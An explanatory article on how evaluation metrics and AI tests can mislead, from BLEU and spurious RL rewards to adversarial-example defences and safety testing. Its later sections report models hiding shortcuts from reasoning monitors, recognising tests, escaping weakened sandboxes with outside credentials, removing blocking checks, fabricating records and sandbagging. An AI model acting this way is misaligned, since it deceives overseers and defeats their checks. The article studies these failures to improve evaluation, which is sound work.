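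The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding but may do little about a habit learned in training. The cause matters less for scoring. If an agent passes a programming task by finding the expected answer in a hidden file, the pass is no evidence that it could have written the program, even if it thought this was allowed. Security tests are an exception, because an agent that breaks into the evaluation system instead of the target has broken the rules but has also shown some skill at hacking. Scoring that attempt as zero would hide the skill the test was meant to measure.

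## Metrics built for earlier kinds of system

A metric can stop working even if nobody leaks the answers or exploits the grader. Most metrics count something simple that usually correlates with quality, such as the words a translation shares with a human one. That correlation may hold for one generation of systems and fail for the next, because a new technique can raise either the count or the quality without raising the other.

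### Counting shared words

For many years, researchers ranked translation systems mainly by BLEU, a metric from 2002 that compares a system's output with a reference translation written by a person. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B penalises short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the output. Repeating a correct word does not raise the score, because each word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference.

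Suppose the reference translation is "the parcel will leave this afternoon". A system that writes "the parcel will leave this morning" gets the time wrong, but the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that appear in the reference are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which gives a BLEU of 0.76. A system that writes "the package goes out this afternoon" is right but scores 0, because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, where such errors partly cancel out, so it can still be used to distinguish a much better system from a much worse one. It is less useful for comparing good systems that choose different words.

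Learned metrics, such as COMET and Google's MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how a person would judge a translation, and they can recognise a paraphrase. Some, called quality-estimation metrics, need only the source text and the translation. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compares many metrics with human ratings, using a correlation that is 1 if a metric and the raters put every pair of translations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. From Chinese to English, the correlation was 0.34 for XCOMET-XL, a learned metric, and 0.10 for sentence-level BLEU. XCOMET-XL was also ahead of BLEU in the other five language pairs, though its correlation there was never above 0.19.

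In the same study, human raters preferred the plain output of Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, to the reference translations in all six language pairs. The references may simply have been poor, but if a system translates better than the person who wrote the reference, a higher overlap with that reference no longer means a better translation.

### Choosing translations by their metric score

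Learned metrics also made a new technique attractive. A language model can produce many translations of the same sentence. The simplest method, greedy decoding, builds a single one by taking the most probable next piece of text at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples n candidates, y₁ to yₙ, and compares each with all the others as if they were references. With u as the metric, it returns the candidate y that maximises

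(1/n) × [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, yₙ)].

The samples stand in for the unknown correct translation, so the winner has the highest expected score under the model's probabilities. Kovacs and colleagues used 128 candidates, which takes 16,384 (128²) comparisons per sentence. They also tested a method that needs less computation and picks the candidate with the best quality-estimation score.

As with the best of ten equal attempts, the top score is likely to be too high, but here retesting the winner doesn't help, because the metric makes the same error every time. A second metric may not help either if it was trained on similar ratings and has similar weaknesses.

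When Kovacs and colleagues used MetricX to choose translations, the average MetricX error score fell from 1.58 to 0.66. Scores on XCOMET-XXL, a different learned metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages per language pair. They generally found that translations chosen using a single metric were no better than those from greedy decoding, and from Chinese to English they rated the translations chosen using MetricX significantly worse.

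In one example, an online seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for inaccuracy and the greedy translation none, but MetricX scored the inaccurate one as better.

Earlier studies with human raters had found that MBR decoding did improve translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains used to come from fluency, which older systems lacked, and that the metric's errors now outweigh the benefit because modern language models are already fluent. This is plausible but untested, since the study covered only one translation model and had one rater per translation. Combining several metrics worked better. The researchers ranked the candidates by each metric and took the one with the best average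 rank, and human raters significantly preferred the result to greedy decoding.

The organisers of WMT, machine translation's annual competition, published an automatic ranking of the 2025 systems but warned entrants that it might favour those that use MBR decoding or quality estimation to choose their output (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). The official ranking, which comes from human raters, replaces the automatic one.

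### Web agents on live sites

Web agents carry out tasks in a browser, such as comparing products or filling in a form. By early 2025, OpenAI and the developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, were reporting success rates close to 90% for their agents on WebVoyager, a popular test that uses real websites. OpenAI's agent was called Operator. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, on which agents scored much lower.

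Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Most come from an older collection of human-written tasks. The researchers sampled 650 tasks from that collection and found 47% invalid or out of date. They call a task easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium if it takes six to ten, and hard if it takes more. Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

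| Agent | Success rate, human grading |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

WebVoyager was easy partly because it covered only 15 websites and a language model had written many of its tasks. Xue and colleagues showed how easy it was by building an agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. The agent solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web and 3% of the hard tasks in that sample.

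WebVoyager's automatic judge was also unreliable. It relied partly on the agent's final message, and agents sometimes reported things they hadn't done. With GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts on the new tasks matched human ones only 74% of the time. It was less accurate on longer attempts because it had to process every screenshot, and Operator often produced more than 100. Xue and colleagues designed a judge that first picks out the important screenshots. Using a stronger model, it agreed with humans about 86% of the time.

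The researchers changed the tasks, the grading and the rule on Google Search all at once, so the fall from about 90% to 61% or 30% doesn't measure how inflated the old scores were. The ban on Google also makes the test stricter than ordinary use, where most people would be happy with an answer found by searching. The comparison between agents is more informative, since they all faced the same conditions. Three agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, so their developers' progress may have been illusory. But Anthropic's agent nearly doubled its success rate between the 3.5 version of October 2024 and the 3.7 version of February 2025, a large gain that would have been hard to see on a test with scores near 90%.

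In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 results on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%, from SeeAct with GPT-5. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 got 40.0% but cost $1,577, compared with $171 for SeeAct. With only 300 tasks, chance could explain the difference between first place and ninth, which scored 36.3%. The leaderboard did not include Operator, and none of its leading agents used a model newer than August 2025, so these results are little guide to how well the agents of late 2026 would do.

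### Mathematics scores that rise with random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers who invent a new reward usually test it by seeing whether the model's score on a mathematics benchmark goes up. This test assumes that a higher score means the reward taught the model something.

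Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested that assumption by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that carried little or no information. They measured the effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

| What training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
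| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or OLMo, an open research model, and sometimes lowered their scores. Many researchers were testing new methods only on Qwen models, so they could easily mistake this effect for a successful method.

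Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the training algorithm's limits on how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so on average only the limits have an effect. They push a probability back up if it falls more than 20% below its old value, and back down if it rises more than 20% above it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pushes roughly balance. Training therefore raises the probability of text the model was already very likely to write.

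The two teams disagree about what the training strengthened. Shao and colleagues point to "code reasoning", which means writing a solution as a computer program without running it. Before training, the Qwen model did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. The share later rose above 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. The increase in code reasoning can therefore explain about 8 of the 21 points, unless code reasoning worked unusually well on the problems where the model switched to it.

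Wu and colleagues argue that the Qwen model was recalling leaked answers. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for a Llama model. They then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, and trained the Qwen model on the 5-step and 10-step problems. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

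That result shows that random rewards don't improve mathematics in general, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Long sums are a different kind of problem from competition questions, as well as being new, and the habit of writing code may help less with them. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are a closer comparison. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while weak and spurious ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has 30 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

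Later work has not settled the argument. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. Its training problems come from data sets that Alibaba did not list as sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and traces the effect to particular layers of the network. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control. If a new reward raises a score no more than random ones do, the gain is not evidence that the new reward works.

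### Settings, seeds and the starting score

Another explanation is that many of the models were better at mathematics before training than the papers reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results. They found that most of the papers had understated the starting scores, for example by using an unsuitable prompt or failing to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. In several cases the trained model did worse than the original model when properly tested.

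*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a standardised MATH-500 score of 64.3% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 15 points above the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues started from. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from correct ones 14.2 instead of 29.1. These figures are rough, because better settings might also have raised the scores after training, but they suggest that most of the gain from random rewards came from learning to cope with the test's format.

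Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much a score can change when the model stays the same. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in the text a model generates. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Moving one model to different computers changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. The researchers recommend running small tests at least ten times and tuning the settings separately for each model.

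They then re-tested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME test. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| The same after RL (Open-RS1) | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| The same after RL (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| The same after RL (LIMR) | 30.7 | 7.8 |
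| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| The same after RL (Open Reasoner Zero) | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The large gains reported for Open-RS1 disappeared. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 test and nothing on the 2025 test, a typical sign of overfitting. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved by similar amounts on both, so reinforcement learning did produce real gains in some cases. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions produced more consistent improvement than reinforcement learning.

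### One attempt or many

Even a gain that survives re-testing can mean two things. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve more reliably the ones it could already sometimes solve. Researchers try to tell these apart with a metric called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

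In practice p is unknown, so evaluators make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

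An invented test with two problems shows how the two measures can disagree:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but didn't expand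 the range of problems they could solve.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the original model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, which suggests that luck wasn't the main explanation. Programming problems provide a cleaner check, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

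Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss of variety after training, but they tested only up to k = 10. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, which fits Yue and colleagues' account. On AIME 2025 it was still 2.2 points ahead at k = 10. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, training with correct rewards raised the Qwen model's performance above the original's best of 16 attempts, although 16 attempts are too few to show that the original could never have reached that level. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning capacity if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues studied open models with up to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so their result doesn't establish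 a limit for much larger training runs.

Pass@1 is the more relevant measure for someone who needs one good answer. Going from 30% to 90% on problem A is a real gain in reliability, even if the model could already solve it occasionally. But pass@1 isn't enough to show that a training method teaches new reasoning, and pass@k with a large k provides better evidence. Large values of k also matter in practice when a program can check every attempt, since a system can then keep trying until one passes.

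### Hallucination detectors graded by word overlap

Word-overlap metrics also distorted research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Hallucination detectors try to flag these statements, often by looking for signs that the model is uncertain. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many used ROUGE, a metric designed for summaries, to decide. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the proportion of each text that the sequence makes up into one score. Researchers commonly label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

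This rule penalises long answers. If the reference has r words and an answer of L words contains them all in order, the score is 2r / (L + r). With a two-word reference, a correct 11-word answer scores 0.31 and passes, but a correct 12-word answer scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. The rule works for systems that reply with only a name or date, but chat models often answer in full sentences.

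Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, re-tested six detectors on answers from two small open models, using GPT-4o mini to decide which answers were wrong. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of questions, a detector based on the model's confidence in its own words fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for the Mistral model. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%, though the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

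ROUGE didn't always inflate detectors' scores. With the Llama model on the same questions, the new labels barely changed the same detector's score and raised another's from 0.521 to 0.605. To check the new labels, people assessed 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. The language-model judge matched their assessments far better than ROUGE did, but 26% of the answers it labelled hallucinations were not, so the corrected scores also contain errors.

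Some detectors had apparently done well under ROUGE because they responded to answer length. The scores from one detector, Eigenscore, correlated with length at 0.83 to 0.89, and ROUGE labelled nearly every long answer as wrong. When Janiak and colleagues lengthened the answers by repeating sentences, measured detection on one data set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length was still a useful signal under the better labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several answers to the same question scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a more complex method that measures how much several answers differ in meaning, scored 0.77 and 0.73.

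## Safety tests beaten by the methods they were meant to judge

Safety tests usually check whether a system avoids doing something, such as breaking a rule or misreading an altered picture, whereas most benchmarks check whether it can do something. When a system passes a safety test, the fault may be gone, or the test may no longer detect it. Image recognition researchers confused these two possibilities years before anyone tested chatbots for dishonesty.

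### Small changes that fool image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Around 2013, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. They call a picture altered this way an adversarial example.

A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes to a picture can matter. Suppose it multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, an attacker who shifts every number by 0.031 in the most harmful direction changes the total by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

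To test a defence against such attacks, researchers ask how badly the classifier does in the worst case. For a picture x with the true label y, they want to know

worst-case loss = max ℓ(x + δ, y), over every change δ that moves no number by more than ε.

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the classifier favours a wrong label, and ε is the size of the allowed change. ε is often set to 0.031, about 8 steps on the 256-step scale computers use for brightness. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly whichever allowed change the attacker picks.

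Nobody can try every change, so evaluators search for a harmful one. They calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each number in the picture increased. They then move every number a little in the direction that raises the loss, trim any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

Such a search gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If it finds a harmful change for 30 pictures out of 100, robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 70%. It could be far lower, because failing to find a harmful change to the other 70 is only weak evidence that none exists.

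### Defences that disabled the search

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence worked even against attackers who knew every detail of the classifier and the defence. Seven of the defences relied on "obfuscated gradients": they denied attackers a usable gradient to guide their search but left the classifier's weakness in place.

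A defence might round every number in a picture to the nearest tenth. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and a search that relies on it has no direction to follow. But moving a number from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough changes like that can still produce a wrong label.

Other defences altered the picture at random, so a gradient calculated in one run was a poor guide to the next. Still others applied the same kind of processing to the picture many times, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large.

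Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. They handled rounding and similar operations by running the defence as normal but calculating the gradient as if those operations had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the search, but good enough over many steps. They dealt with random alterations by averaging the gradient over many runs, and with repeated processing by rewriting the search to cover only pictures that the processing would leave unchanged.

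Under these attacks, the accuracy of six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9%, with changes no larger than their own papers had allowed. The seventh kept 55%, apparently because the attack worked imperfectly in practice, since the principle behind the defence offered no protection. Some papers had combined their new method with an older one called adversarial training, and for those the figures describe the new method alone.

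The other two defences both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the classifier to label them correctly. Under attack, the first still labelled 47% of pictures correctly and the second 15%, although the attack on the second changed the pictures only about half as much as usual. An undefended classifier labels 95% of the same kind of picture correctly when nobody attacks it. Even the best of the nine defences therefore had a serious weakness, although its developers' claims held up.

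Some of the defences broke the gradient by accident, not through an attempt to cheat. A team that saw repeated attacks fail had an obvious reason to think its defence worked.

### Attacks designed for each defence

The remedy is adaptive evaluation, in which the evaluator studies how a defence works and redesigns the test to probe its weak points. This was the accepted standard by 2020, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the developers of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, because the attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence.

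That conclusion limits the usefulness of a standard attack suite, which runs the same attacks against every defence. This makes results comparable and catches careless mistakes. But because the attacks are public and fixed, researchers can end up choosing whatever design happens to defeat them, just as they can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. A suite is most useful as a first test. It can rule out weak defences, but researchers still need to design an attack specifically for each defence that passes.

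There are also ways to notice that an attack has malfunctioned. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the classifier's internal workings does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
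- A larger allowed change doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

In each case, a search with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as a weaker one. The third sign is especially clear because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so anything less than complete success means that the search is stuck. Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, since its gradients can be misleading in ways the checks don't detect.

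A few approaches have survived adaptive tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up, but it works poorly for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training left out. Randomised smoothing has the classifier vote on many noisy copies of a picture. If the vote is lopsided enough, a mathematical proof guarantees that no change below a certain size could overturn it. The guarantee doesn't depend on an attack failing to find such a change, but it typically doesn't cover even all the changes too small for people to see, and the voting takes a lot of computing power.

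In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where most of the published defences they tested against harmful or manipulated prompts failed once the attacks were adapted to them.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current safety tests examine how a model behaves when it could cheat or deceive. The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts is an important source of evidence, and developers often have another model check it for signs of misbehaviour. This check works only if the reasoning reflects what influences the model's actions, and training can weaken that connection.

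Penalising a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning can weaken the connection between that reasoning and what the model does. The developer may want to stop the shortcuts, but the penalty depends only on what the model writes.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what can happen. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a task. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and discussing a shortcut costs 0.8 points. The average rewards are then:

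| What the model does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, the model gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the shortcut. With the penalty, it gets five times as much reward for a shortcut it doesn't mention as for one it discusses, so training favours leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning. A monitor that counts discussed shortcuts will show an improvement whether the model has stopped taking them or has only stopped writing about them. Someone who saw only that count could easily conclude that the penalty had made the model more honest. METR thinks fewer visible faults in future models could be a worse sign.

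Google says in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the model's reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, doubts that this is enough, because training may also put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

Models can leave shortcuts out of their reasoning even without such a penalty. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short*, models earned points for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints in the questions. They learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but their reasoning disclosed this in less than 2% of cases and often gave an invented justification for the wrong answer instead.

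A model can leave out a hint without the rest of its reasoning being false. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava re-examined explanations that had been judged unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint. For some models, more than half of these explanations counted as faithful by other measures, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them.

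A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor that reads it. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of them. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%, possibly because closely related models have similar blind spots. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. Exame mentions other tests in which monitors caught more problems when they could also read the reasoning. The simulation is a good reason to check whether the reasoning helps a given monitor before relying on it.

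### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so the tests among them were not hard to spot. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

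OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained two OpenAI models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. After the training, however, the models' reasoning referred more explicitly to the possibility of a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed those remarks and decreased when they added similar ones, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

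Anthropic tried to measure how much of a model's improvement on safety tests came from recognising that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Researchers then suppressed internal activity that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness explained some of the measured improvement, and the rest appears to be real. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

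Newer models notice tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also judges awareness to be much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, and finds mixed evidence on whether it affects the results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

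That makes one of Anthropic's most impressive safety results harder to interpret. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may well reflect better training, but a model might also recognise a weak sandbox and a task it can't solve honestly as a test. The rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

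### When awareness makes a model look worse

In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a study which found that six models were worse at heeding warnings in a test than in similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

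The likely explanation is that the models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

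A simple formula covers errors in both directions. Let a be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, and b the share in real use. Let s be its rate of misbehaviour when it is suspicious and u its rate when it is not. If the cases are otherwise alike,

rate in the test − rate in real use = (a − b) × (s − u).

If a = 70% and b = 15%, which are within OpenAI's ranges, and suspicion lowers misbehaviour from 5% to 1%, the test will show a rate of 2.2% when the real one is 4.4%. If suspicion instead raises misbehaviour from 1% to 5%, the test will show 3.8% when the real rate is 1.6%. The formula also implies that suspicion does not distort the measurement if it is equally common in both settings, because a − b is then zero.

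Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's largest gap. The published ranges allow a difference between a and b of at most 79 points, so voiced suspicion would have to lower a model's success rate by at least 47 points to produce the gap of 37.4 points. A drop that large is possible, but it is more than the difference between guessing the right purpose and guessing the opposite one. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, so the test cases may have been harder. Models may also have had suspicions that they didn't write down.

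The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. Six models are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a test can give the wrong rate and still rank models roughly correctly.

### How developers have responded

OpenAI and Anthropic say they are making their tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, and OpenAI has models continue real conversations with the identifying details removed. The clues that reveal a test are often small inconsistencies, such as an odd response from a simulated tool, so realism has to keep improving. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

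It is also hard to tell whether a test has become more realistic. Evaluators mostly judge this by how often a model says it suspects a test, but Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. As with shortcuts, models that mention tests less often could be noticing them less or only saying so less.

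For that reason both companies also monitor models outside the tests, during training and in real work at their own offices. Monitors miss things, though, and a rare failure may not appear for a long time. OpenAI has also begun to use auditor agents, which search for misbehaviour by changing a task, observing how a model responds and changing the task again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data.

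The auditors' work is a kind of adaptive evaluation, and it has the same limitation as attacks on image classifiers. A failure they provoke is good evidence of a weakness, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

Evaluation awareness can also affect tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's report says that a model could deliberately do badly on such a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so on a person's instructions or of its own accord, for example to improve its chances of release. The test would then understate what the model can do, and could hide a real gain in a dangerous ability.

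### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety test's scores can be misleading even if models don't recognise or evade the test. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on many safety benchmarks and found that many of the scores correlated highly with general capability and training compute. Developers can use such benchmarks to present ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to.

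Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line fitted to many models predicts a safety score of 20 + 0.8 × capability. A developer's old model scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety, as predicted. Its new model scores 70 for capability and 77 for safety. The developer can truthfully advertise a 17-point gain in safety, but the line predicts 16 of those points from capability alone, which leaves only 1 point that could be due to a new safety method.

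Those 16 points may still make people safer. A model that knows more about medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about doses, whichever kind of research improved it. The correlation mainly undermines claims about what caused the gain. It gives no reason to think that a special safety method was responsible, or that the model would refrain from harm when greater ability makes harm easier.

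The line can also overstate the effect of capability. If developers improved their safety training while building stronger models, capability and safety scores would rise together even if safety training caused the whole gain in safety scores. Comparing models of similar capability but different safety training would help separate the two effects.

*Safetywashing* proposes that safety research should focus on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability. The cheating rates described earlier look more promising by this standard, since they differ widely between recent models and the AI Security Institute saw no clear trend with capability.

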